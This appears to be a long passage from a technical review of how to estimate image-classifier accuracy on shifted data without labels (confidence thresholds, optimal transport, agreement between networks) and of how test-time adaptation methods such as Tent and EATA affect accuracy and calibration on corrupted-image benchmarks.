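Averages also hide how badly an estimate can fail on a single test set. Plots in *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport* (Lu, Qin and colleagues, 2023) show that ATC estimated an error of around 10% for some of the Nonliving-26 test sets when the true error was close to 100%. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, also found that ATC was generally inaccurate for networks that do poorly on the shifted data.

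Lu and colleagues link these failures to the tendency, noted earlier, of inaccurate networks to assign most images to a few classes. They measure it as the distance between the predicted and the true class shares:

label gap = ½ Σₖ |share predicted as class k − true share of class k|

The error rate can't be lower than this label gap. If a network calls 60% of the images "frog" when only 10% show frogs, at least half its answers are wrong. On CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, average confidence was further from the true accuracy when the label gap was larger.

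Like average entropy, ATC and average confidence don't use this information. Calculating the label gap requires the true class shares. These are unknown without labels, but it may be reasonable to assume they haven't changed since training.

### Optimal transport

Lu and colleagues assume that the target images have the same class shares as the source data. Their method gives every target image a label while keeping those shares fixed. The penalty for giving an image label y is 1 − p(y), where p(y) is the probability the network assigns to y. The method uses optimal transport to find the assignment with the lowest average penalty, and takes that average as the estimated error.

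Suppose a network predicts "frog" with 90% confidence for each of four pictures, and half the source images were trucks and half were frogs. Average confidence gives an estimated error of 10%. The transport method must label two of the pictures "truck" to match the source proportions. Each "truck" label adds 0.9 to the total and each "frog" label adds 0.1, so the estimated error is (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.9 + 0.9) / 4 = 50%. This is correct if two of the pictures do show trucks and the other two show frogs.

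The estimate is never lower than the one from average confidence, because averaging confidence amounts to giving every image its lowest-cost label. If the class shares are unchanged, the estimate is also at least half the label gap, however poorly calibrated the network is. A second version, based on ATC, counts the images whose cost exceeds a threshold set on source data.

In the two-cluster example, transport helps only with the shift by +1, which makes the classifier label 65% of the images positive. Restoring equal class shares raises the estimated error from 8.1% to about 16%, close to the true 15.7%, although the version with a threshold overshoots to 20%. Noise and low contrast leave the predicted classes balanced, so there is nothing to reassign, and both versions of transport give the same wrong estimates as average confidence and ATC.

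On real corruptions, the scatter plots show that both versions' estimates stayed accurate even where the error was high. Across the conditions of CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, the R² between the basic estimate and the true error was at least 0.992 for each of three networks. This suggests that severe corruption often makes real networks predict some classes more than others, unlike the symmetrical noise in the example.

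The version with a threshold also reduced the misses on new kinds, but it was still off by 5.9 points on Entity-30 and 10.5 on Nonliving-26, compared with 8.6 and 16.6 for ATC with entropy. The published figures for new kinds on Entity-13 and Living-17 are identical for seven of the eight methods, so one of those rows is probably a copying mistake.

The method's weakness is its assumption about class shares. If all four pictures in the example showed frogs, the true error would be zero, but the estimate would still be 50%. When Lu and colleagues made the class shares slightly uneven, the threshold version's mean estimation error on CIFAR-10-C rose from 1.7 to 4.0 points, above that of ATC with entropy (3.1). On CIFAR-100-C, the threshold version's error hardly changed and stayed far below ATC's.

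### The spread of predictions over classes

Deng and colleagues (2023) use the same information without assigning labels. They put the output probabilities for n images and k classes into a table with one row per image, and calculate its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. This sum is large if the predictions are confident and together cover many classes. Dividing it by √(min(n, k) · n) gives a score of at most 1.

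| Predictions for four pictures, two classes | Average entropy (nats) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Two certain "frog", two certain "truck" | 0 | 1.00 |
| Four certain "frog" | 0 | 0.71 |
| Four split evenly | 0.69 | 0.50 |

The first two rows have the same average entropy, but the score falls when all the predictions go to one class. It falls further with more classes. If every prediction is "frog" with certainty, the score is 0.32 for ten classes and 0.03 for a thousand, given enough images.

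Using the score to estimate accuracy requires a line fitted on labelled shifts. The score also assumes that the images cover the classes fairly evenly, so a collection containing only frogs gets a low score even if every prediction is right. In 2025, Deng and colleagues again treated high confidence and an even spread of predictions across classes as joint signs of a good model. The weak correlation for ConvNeXt on ImageNet-C showed that this combination isn't always enough.

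### Agreement between networks

Another approach compares the answers of different networks. The simplest version trains two networks on the same data from different random starts and estimates the error as the share of target images on which they disagree. It assumes the networks are calibrated on the target, on average over possible training runs. If the two networks make the same mistakes, they never disagree, and the estimate is zero however many mistakes they make.

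Garg and colleagues found that disagreement between models predicted accuracy less well than ATC on all the corruption benchmarks. On BREEDS test sets with subpopulations absent from training, the disagreement estimates were off by 20.6 to 29.6 percentage points, about as much as estimates from average confidence.

Baek and colleagues use agreement differently. Earlier research had found that, across many networks, accuracy on shifted data often follows a straight line when plotted against accuracy on source data. The plot uses a probit scale, which replaces an accuracy by Φ⁻¹(accuracy), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The line is

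Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) = a · Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + b

Fitting a and b this way requires labelled target images. Baek and colleagues found that when such a line exists, the agreement between pairs of networks, which can be measured without labels, follows almost the same line. Their method fits a and b to the agreements of many pairs, then uses the line to predict a network's target accuracy from its source accuracy. A refined version also uses how often that network agrees with each of the others on the target images.

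For fog on CIFAR-10-C, with all severities pooled, the line fitted to accuracy had a = 0.834 and b = −0.228, and the line fitted to agreement had a = 0.870 and b = −0.239. For a network with 95% accuracy on clean images, the accuracy line predicts 87.4% accuracy on foggy images, and the agreement line, which needs no labels, predicts 88.3%.

The table compares the estimators with ATC on corrupted images. Both methods in each row used the same networks. Errors are in percentage points, averaged over all five severities. Where ATC has two figures, they are for confidence and entropy.

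| Estimator and study | Corrupted images | Mean error | ATC's mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement, Garg and colleagues | CIFAR-10-C | 6.6 | 4.3 / 3.9 |
| Disagreement, Garg and colleagues | CIFAR-100-C | 9.9 | 4.8 / 4.9 |
| Disagreement, Garg and colleagues | ImageNet-C | 6.3 | 2.5 / 4.9 |
| Transport with threshold, Lu and colleagues | CIFAR-10-C | 1.7 | 4.2 / 3.4 |
| Transport with threshold, Lu and colleagues | CIFAR-100-C | 2.6 | 6.8 / 6.6 |
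| Transport with threshold, Lu and colleagues | ImageNet-C | 1.4 | 1.6 / 3.4 |
| Agreement line, Baek and colleagues | CIFAR-10-C, fog | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Agreement line, Baek and colleagues | CIFAR-10-C, snow | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Agreement line, Baek and colleagues | CIFAR-10-C, saturation | 0.4 | 0.7 |

The agreement line has only a small lead on these averages. Its main advantage was that it was as accurate for weak networks as for strong ones, whereas ATC was less accurate for weak ones.

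It is also possible to tell without labels when the method is likely to fail, because if the agreements don't follow a line, the accuracies probably don't either. The R² of the agreement line was only 0.23 on tumour images from new hospitals and 0.42 on wildlife photographs from new cameras. The method was off by 5.5 points on the tumour images and 5.0 on the wildlife photographs, compared with about 12 for ATC on both. Average confidence was slightly more accurate than either method on the wildlife photographs, with an error of 4.5 points.

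Some corruptions may trigger this warning. On CIFAR-10, the agreement line was weaker for ordinary Gaussian noise than for noise with the same statistical structure as the photographs. There is no proof that the two lines must match, and they generally don't for other kinds of classifier, such as random forests. The method also needs at least three networks, though these can be snapshots of one network taken during training. On a newly collected CIFAR-10 test set, it was off by 2.2 points with snapshots and 1.1 with separately trained networks.

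### Retraining and changes of label

Two further methods train a network on the target images and measure what changes. Yu and colleagues' Projection Norm labels the target images with the original network's predictions, trains a second network on those labels, and measures the distance between the two networks' parameters. A greater distance goes with a higher error rate, but converting the distance into an error rate again requires labelled shifts.

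Yu and colleagues found that their method's mistakes were nearly uncorrelated with those of existing estimators, so combining it with one of them improves the prediction. It was also the only method they tested that gave useful results on images deliberately altered to fool the network.

In the comparison by Lu and colleagues, Projection Norm's advantage over ATC depended on the dataset. Averaged over three networks, the R² with true error on CIFAR-10-C was 0.880 for Projection Norm and 0.769 for ATC. On CIFAR-100-C the two were about equal (0.868 and 0.873), and average entropy was higher than both, at 0.900. Lu and colleagues note that Projection Norm tends to overestimate error when the class proportions change.

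*The Entropy Enigma* (2024) instead counts how many predicted labels change while a model minimizes entropy on the target images. It weights each change by how confident the original prediction was relative to the others:

weighted flips = Σᵢ flipᵢ · cᵢ

Here flipᵢ is 1 if the label of image i changes and 0 otherwise, and cᵢ is the image's confidence percentile before adaptation. A changed label counts 0.9 if the original prediction was more confident than 90% of the others, and 0.1 if it was more confident than only 10%. The method tracks the first 1,000 images and converts the total into an accuracy estimate using a curve fitted on clean ImageNet images and held-out ImageNet-C corruptions.

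This method uses confident predictions that turn out to be unstable, which ATC would count as correct. But a confident mistake that adaptation doesn't change adds nothing to the total. The method also assumes that the curve holds for shifts unlike the corruptions used to fit it. That assumption failed badly for the regression version of DoC on ImageNet-A.

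## What adapting the model does to the relation

Test-time adaptation changes the network during use, usually by lowering the entropy of its predictions. This may make the network more accurate or only more certain, and the fall in entropy alone doesn't show which has happened.

### Tent's two steps

Tent works on a network's normalization layers. For each channel (one of the features that a layer computes), such a layer subtracts a mean μ, divides by a standard deviation σ, and then applies a learned scale γ and shift β:

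output = γ · (x − μ) / σ + β

In the residual networks that Wang and colleagues used, μ and σ normally keep the values they had at the end of training. For each batch of unlabelled test images, Tent does two things:

1. It recomputes μ and σ from the batch.
2. It works out how the batch's average entropy depends on every γ and β, and moves each of them a small step in the direction that lowers entropy.

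Tent updates only the scales (γ) and shifts (β), which are less than 1% of the network's parameters. By default, it updates them after the network has made its predictions for a batch, so the change affects only later batches. Wang and colleagues note that minimizing the entropy of a single prediction has the trivial solution of putting all the probability on the class that is already most probable. They try to prevent this by averaging the entropy over a batch in which all images share the same γ and β.

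In the two-cluster illustration, the first step alone undoes two of the three distortions. Adding 1 to every feature moves the batch mean to 1, and subtracting that mean puts the clusters back at −1.5 and 1.5. Low contrast halves the standard deviation, and dividing by the smaller value restores the original spread. In both cases, the classifier returns to 93.3% accuracy and perfect calibration. The third distortion, noise, makes the clusters overlap more, and rescaling can't reverse that. The step lowers average confidence from 93% to about 91% but leaves accuracy at 77.3%.

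The first step also needs a batch with the usual mix of classes. If 90% of the images were positive, the mean would be 1.2 even without distortion. Subtracting it would put the centre of the positive cluster at 0.3, and the classifier would misclassify 38% of the positive images.

In the second step, raising γ makes the probabilities more extreme. Doubling γ in the clean example more than halves average entropy and raises average confidence from 93.3% to 96.9%, but changes no answers. Changing β moves the threshold, which can help or harm. Suppose the classifier skips the first step and can only move its threshold to lower entropy.

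| Shift of the features | Threshold | Accuracy | Average entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0 (before adaptation) | 84.3% | 0.187 |
| +1 | 1 (after adaptation) | 93.3% | 0.166 |
| +2 | 0 (before adaptation) | 65.4% | 0.169 |
| +2 | −1 (during adaptation) | 53.3% | 0.083 |

After a shift of 1, entropy falls as the threshold moves towards the midpoint between the clusters, so minimizing entropy corrects the classifier. After a shift of 2, entropy falls only if the threshold moves the other way, past both clusters. The classifier then labels every image positive, with entropy near zero and 50% accuracy. The change from the first outcome to the second happens at a shift of about 1.3.

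### What each step adds on CIFAR-10-C

In *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026) measured the two steps separately on all 75 conditions of CIFAR-10-C. They started each condition with a fresh copy of a WideResNet-28-10, a convolutional network trained on clean images. Each condition had 10,000 images in batches of 200, so Tent made 50 updates.

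| Severity | Unadapted accuracy | New statistics only | Tent | Added by the entropy step | Share of remaining errors it removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.9% | 90.4% | 90.9% | 0.5 points | 5% |
| 2 | 81.3% | 88.3% | 89.1% | 0.8 points | 7% |
| 3 | 74.9% | 86.5% | 87.6% | 1.1 points | 8% |
| 4 | 67.6% | 83.4% | 84.8% | 1.4 points | 8% |
| 5 | 56.5% | 79.6% | 81.4% | 1.9 points | 9% |

Nearly all the improvement comes from the new statistics. At severity 5 they add 23 points, while minimizing entropy adds less than two. The new statistics help most under noise, adding 26 points on average, even though they can't repair noise in the two-cluster illustration. In a deep network, noise probably also shifts the average activity of inner layers, which new statistics can correct.

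Guha Majumdar and Saha caution that Tent's lead over new statistics alone isn't firmly established, because the confidence intervals for the two average gains overlap. But those intervals are wide mainly because the conditions differ so much. Comparing the two methods within each condition would be more sensitive, and Tent's average is higher at every severity.

Wang and colleagues found a larger contribution from the entropy step. At severity 5 on CIFAR-10-C, new statistics alone lowered the error rate from 40.8% to 17.3%, and Tent, which adds the entropy step, lowered it to 14.3%. On CIFAR-100-C, the corresponding error rates were 67.2%, 42.6% and 37.3%. They adapted the network to all the images before recording its answers, which gives the entropy step more chance to help.

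### Why the harm was at low severity

On CIFAR-10-C, the entropy minimization step helped most at severity 5, although it might be expected to reinforce mistakes there if entropy separates right from wrong answers less well under heavy corruption. Tent was less accurate than the unadapted network in only six conditions, all of them mild or moderate: brightness at severities 1 to 3, and fog, contrast and defocus blur at severity 1.

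The order of the steps may explain much of this. By the time Tent starts minimizing entropy, new statistics have already raised accuracy at severity 5 to nearly 80%, higher than the unadapted network's accuracy at severity 3. Tent therefore minimizes the entropy of a network that is already fairly accurate. Under impulse noise at severity 5, the hardest condition, the unadapted network classifies only 27.1% of images correctly. New statistics raise this to 63.7%, and Tent reaches 67.0%.

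Minimizing entropy can also help when some confident predictions are wrong. All the images in a batch affect the same scales and shifts, so an update can help if the right predictions outweigh the wrong ones.

Adaptation has little room to improve accuracy at low severity. In the conditions where it did harm, the unadapted network was at least 90% accurate, and its old statistics were probably close to ideal. The new statistics come from only 200 images, so they are noisier than those from the whole training set. Under brightness at severity 1, new statistics alone lowered accuracy by 0.79 points. Tent, which also minimizes entropy, lowered it by 1.14 points, so most of the harm came from the new statistics.

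The experiment covers one network and one dataset. Guha Majumdar and Saha didn't record the entropy of individual predictions, so their results don't show how well entropy ranked right and wrong answers at any severity. Entropy may still have ranked them well at severity 5, in which case there would be no paradox.

### Collapse when the entropy step works alone

In *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching*, Bar, Shaer and Romano (2024) ran Tent on a ResNet-50 with group normalization and a ViT with layer normalization. Both kinds of layer compute their statistics within each image, during training and afterwards, so Tent has no batch statistics to re-estimate and only minimizes entropy. Bar and colleagues also gave Tent one image at a time, which removes the protection of averaging over a batch.

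The results for the ResNet at severity 5 include some severe collapses. EATA, which learns only from predictions below an entropy cut-off, did much better.

| Corruption | Unadapted accuracy | Tent | EATA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 34.0% | 1.9% | 47.3% |
| Snow | 40.3% | 22.4% | 45.1% |
| Frost | 47.0% | 27.9% | 45.0% |
| Gaussian noise | 22.1% | 12.2% | 31.2% |
| Contrast | 36.3% | 42.7% | 45.1% |
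| Pixelation | 29.2% | 49.7% | 48.7% |
| Mean of all 15 types | 31.4% | 25.5% | 38.6% |

Tent lowered accuracy under 11 of the 15 corruption types, and initial accuracy was a poor guide to which ones. Accuracy under frost fell 19 points from 47.0%, while accuracy under pixelation rose 20 points from 29.2%.

The ViT didn't collapse under any corruption. Tent raised its average accuracy from 51.7% to 62.2%, with gains from 56.6% to 68.4% under fog and from 31.9% to 61.9% under contrast. Tent can therefore help without new statistics, even when accuracy starts low. It doesn't help every ViT, though. In tests by Sabour and colleagues on CIFAR-100-C at severity 5, a ViT-B/16 scored 61.2% with Tent and 61.6% without adaptation.

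Bar and colleagues use a two-cluster example to explain how the model can collapse. Their clusters are closer together, centred at −1 and 1, so more of the features lie near the threshold, where entropy is high. Minimizing entropy then moves the threshold away from both clusters, even if the data haven't shifted, and the classifier assigns every image to the same class.

### Early success and later failure

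*The Entropy Enigma*, whose method of estimating accuracy also relies on adaptation, proposes an explanation for why minimizing entropy first raises accuracy and then lowers it. The first updates move the network's internal features for test images closer to those of training images, but after many updates the test features move far away from the training features.

The number of updates fits this account. Guha Majumdar and Saha updated their network 50 times per condition, while Bar and colleagues updated their ResNet about 37,500 times, once for each image. However, the networks, datasets and step sizes differed too, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of running for longer. Guha Majumdar and Saha also ran Tent on 256 batches in a row, switching between six corruptions at severity 5 without resetting the network. Accuracy on Gaussian noise was 74.4% the first time and 76.4% when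 the noise returned 160 batches later, though the network might still have failed in a longer run.

Long adaptation runs don't always raise error. Wang and colleagues adapted a network trained on photographs of house numbers to handwritten digits. Its error rate fell from 18.2% to 10.0% after one pass through the new images, 8.2% after ten and 6.5% after a hundred. In the opposite direction, from handwritten digits to house numbers, Tent raised the error rate from 71.3% to 79.8%. The starting point may therefore matter as much as the number of updates, as it does in the two-cluster illustration.

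Wang and colleagues also found that, under Gaussian noise, new statistics moved features closer to those of clean images, while Tent moved them further away but closer to those of a network tuned with the correct labels. The features that help on noisy images may therefore not be the ones the network would produce without the noise, which complicates the idea that early success comes from restoring the original features.

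### Confidence can rise faster than accuracy

Clean images have no corruption for adaptation to correct, so testing on them isolates its effect on confidence. When Bar and colleagues ran Tent on clean ImageNet images, the ResNet's accuracy fell only from 79.95% to 79.63%, but its ECE rose from 0.024 to 0.089. The ViT's ECE rose only from 0.010 to 0.014.

Nam, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation*, found a similar drift on corrupted images. As Tent adapted a network to Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10-C, calibration error rose steadily to three times its initial value. They consider this consistent with the eventual failure that *The Entropy Enigma* describes.

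After adaptation, ECE measured separately for right and wrong answers rose with severity in both groups. Accuracy is 100% among right answers, so their ECE is 100% minus average confidence, while accuracy is zero among wrong answers, so their ECE equals average confidence. The adapted network therefore becomes less confident when it is right and more confident when it is wrong as corruption gets stronger. This brings the average confidence of the two groups closer together, which probably weakens ranking as well as calibration.

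A temperature fitted on clean images doesn't correct the adapted network's overconfidence. Nam and colleagues used such a temperature with a ResNet-50 adapted by Tent. On CIFAR-10-C at severity 5, the network had an average ECE of 22.7% and an error rate of 22.9%, so its ECE was about what it would be if it were nearly 100% confident in every answer. They propose randomly changing the statistics of an image's early features several times and measuring how often the answer stays the same. Using this agreement as the confidence, with an adjustment for networks that ignore the image's content, lowered ECE to 6.4% without changing the answers.

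### When Tent improves calibration

*MIRA* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) compared Tent with the unadapted network, rather than the start of a run with its end, and found that Tent greatly reduced expected calibration error (ECE).

| Network and data | Adaptation | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt, CIFAR-100-C | None | 53.6% | 74.6% | 0.211 |
| ResNeXt, CIFAR-100-C | Tent | 67.8% | 74.6% | 0.069 |
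| ResNet-50, ImageNet-C | None | 17.9% | 33.2% | 0.154 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-C | Tent | 36.6% | 40.9% | 0.048 |
| ResNet-34, ImageNet-C | None | 18.4% | 37.4% | 0.190 |
| ResNet-34, ImageNet-C | Tent | 34.2% | 40.5% | 0.064 |
| ResNet-34, ImageNet-C | Tent, entropy loss doubled | 36.6% | 43.9% | 0.073 |

All three networks are badly overconfident before adaptation, and Tent improves their calibration because accuracy rises toward confidence. On CIFAR-100-C, accuracy rises by 14 points while average confidence doesn't change.

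This is compatible with Nam and colleagues' threefold rise. New statistics improve accuracy from the first batch, while minimizing entropy raises confidence gradually over many updates. ECE could therefore drop sharply at first, then climb, and still end below that of the unadapted network. The last two rows of the table support this reading. Doubling the weight on entropy raised accuracy by another 2.4 points but confidence by 3.3, so calibration worsened.

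More updates per batch may do much more damage. Kim and colleagues tested CLIP with a version of Tent that makes ten updates per batch and found an ECE of 0.481 and 31.3% accuracy on CIFAR-100-C. In Sabour and colleagues' tests, an unadapted CLIP of the same size had an ECE of 0.063 and 35.8% accuracy on that benchmark at severity 5. The gap in ECE is very large, though the two studies may differ in other ways.

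Tent, which adapts a network by minimizing its prediction entropy, doesn't make every network overconfident. Kim and colleagues found that under ImageNet-C's fog at severity 5, a ResNet-34's confidence stayed above its accuracy throughout adaptation, while the confidence of EfficientNet-B0, also a convolutional network, stayed below its accuracy.

Their method, MIRA, adds small random changes to the network's last layer and gives less weight in the update to predictions that change a lot, even if their entropy is low. With the ResNet-34, MIRA reached 37.0% accuracy and an ECE of 0.044. Its accuracy is only slightly better than that of Tent with a doubled loss, so the main benefit is in calibration. Without the weighting, it kept most of its accuracy gain over ordinary Tent.

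### Damage without entropy minimization

Adaptation can harm calibration even if it never minimizes entropy. PEA, a method from 2026, uses feature statistics to align the network's inner layers step by step, without gradients. In Sabour and colleagues' tests at severity 5, it raised a ViT-B/16's accuracy on CIFAR-100-C from 61.6% to 75.7%, but it also raised the model's ECE from 10.1 to 18.0 points. On ImageNet-C, PEA raised a ViT's ECE from 11.5 to 33.4 points, but on CIFAR-10-C it lowered a smaller ViT's ECE from 13.5 to 11.4.

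These averages don't show whether PEA makes networks overconfident or underconfident. The unadapted ImageNet network was already strongly underconfident under fog, so the rise in ECE may have a different cause than in Tent. Either way, anyone who uses the network's confidence to decide which answers to accept would have to set a new cut-off after adaptation, even though accuracy improves.

Minimizing entropy can even improve calibration if it can change the network only in limited ways. Sabour and colleagues first trained small corrections to a network's inner layers, then minimized entropy at test time to adjust only the strength of each correction. For the versions trained with clean images, this second stage lowered the ViTs' ECE on all three benchmarks, for example from 17.8 to 13.0 points on ImageNet-C. For CLIP, it lowered ECE from 10.3 to 5.0 points on CIFAR-100-C but raised it from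 4.5 to 12.9 on ImageNet-C.

### Filtering by entropy

EATA's advantage over Tent on the ResNet-50 suggests that leaving out high-entropy predictions can prevent collapse. But EATA also skips redundant images and penalizes large changes to important parameters, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of leaving them out. Bar and colleagues come closer to isolating it. When they added an entropy filter to their own adaptation method and gave low-entropy predictions more weight, average accuracy at severity 5 rose from 32.5% to 38.9% for the ResNet and from 60.6% to 67.4% for the ViT.

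Filtering did less for calibration. On clean ImageNet images, EATA raised the ResNet's ECE to 0.071, not far below Tent's 0.089. In Kim and colleagues' tests on ImageNet-C with a ResNet-50, EATA was more accurate than Tent (40.0% compared with 36.6%) but had a slightly higher ECE (0.055 compared with 0.048). A filter can keep uncertain predictions from influencing the network, but confident predictions still become more confident, and some of those are wrong, as noted in DeYO's critique.

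An unsuitable filter can also stop a model from adapting. On CIFAR-10-C, Guha Majumdar and Saha found that their version of EATA differed from new statistics alone by only 0.09 points on average. The filter for redundant predictions is a likelier cause than the filter for reliable predictions, to which they attribute the result. The redundancy filter discards any prediction whose cosine similarity to the average of earlier predictions is above 0.05. If that average is even over ten classes, every possible prediction has a similarity of at least 0.32, so the filter discards everything. With 1,000 classes the minimum is 0.03, so some predictions can pass.

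### Matching entropy instead of minimizing it

Bar and colleagues propose making the entropies on test images resemble those on clean images instead of pushing them towards zero. Their method records the distribution of entropies on unlabelled clean images. In its ideal form, a test prediction whose entropy is higher than that of 70% of the other test predictions gets a target higher than 70% of the clean entropies. The method then adjusts the network's scales and shifts to bring the prediction's entropy closer to its target. If the test images are clean, the targets equal the current values and the network should hardly change. The ResNet's ECE stayed at 0.024 on clean ImageNet images.

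In the two-cluster example, matching restores accuracy after a shift of 1. On ImageNet-C, it had the best average accuracy of the methods compared, for both networks. But predictions can have normal-looking entropies and still be wrong. With matching, the ResNet's accuracy fell from 40.3% to 21.6% under snow and from 18.6% to 9.1% under elastic transformation.

Matching also weakens entropy as a warning sign. Bar and colleagues used the entropies to accumulate statistical evidence that the images had changed. Under brightness at severity 1, this evidence kept growing for an unadapted ResNet but levelled off with adaptation, because the entropies had become hard to distinguish from those of clean images. Adaptation doesn't remove all the errors that corruption causes, though. At severity 5, the adapted ViT's average accuracy was 67.4%, compared with 84.5% for the original network on clean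 images. A monitor that uses only the adapted network's entropy could therefore stop signalling a change while many of the extra errors remain. Running a frozen copy of the original network alongside the adapted one would preserve the warning.
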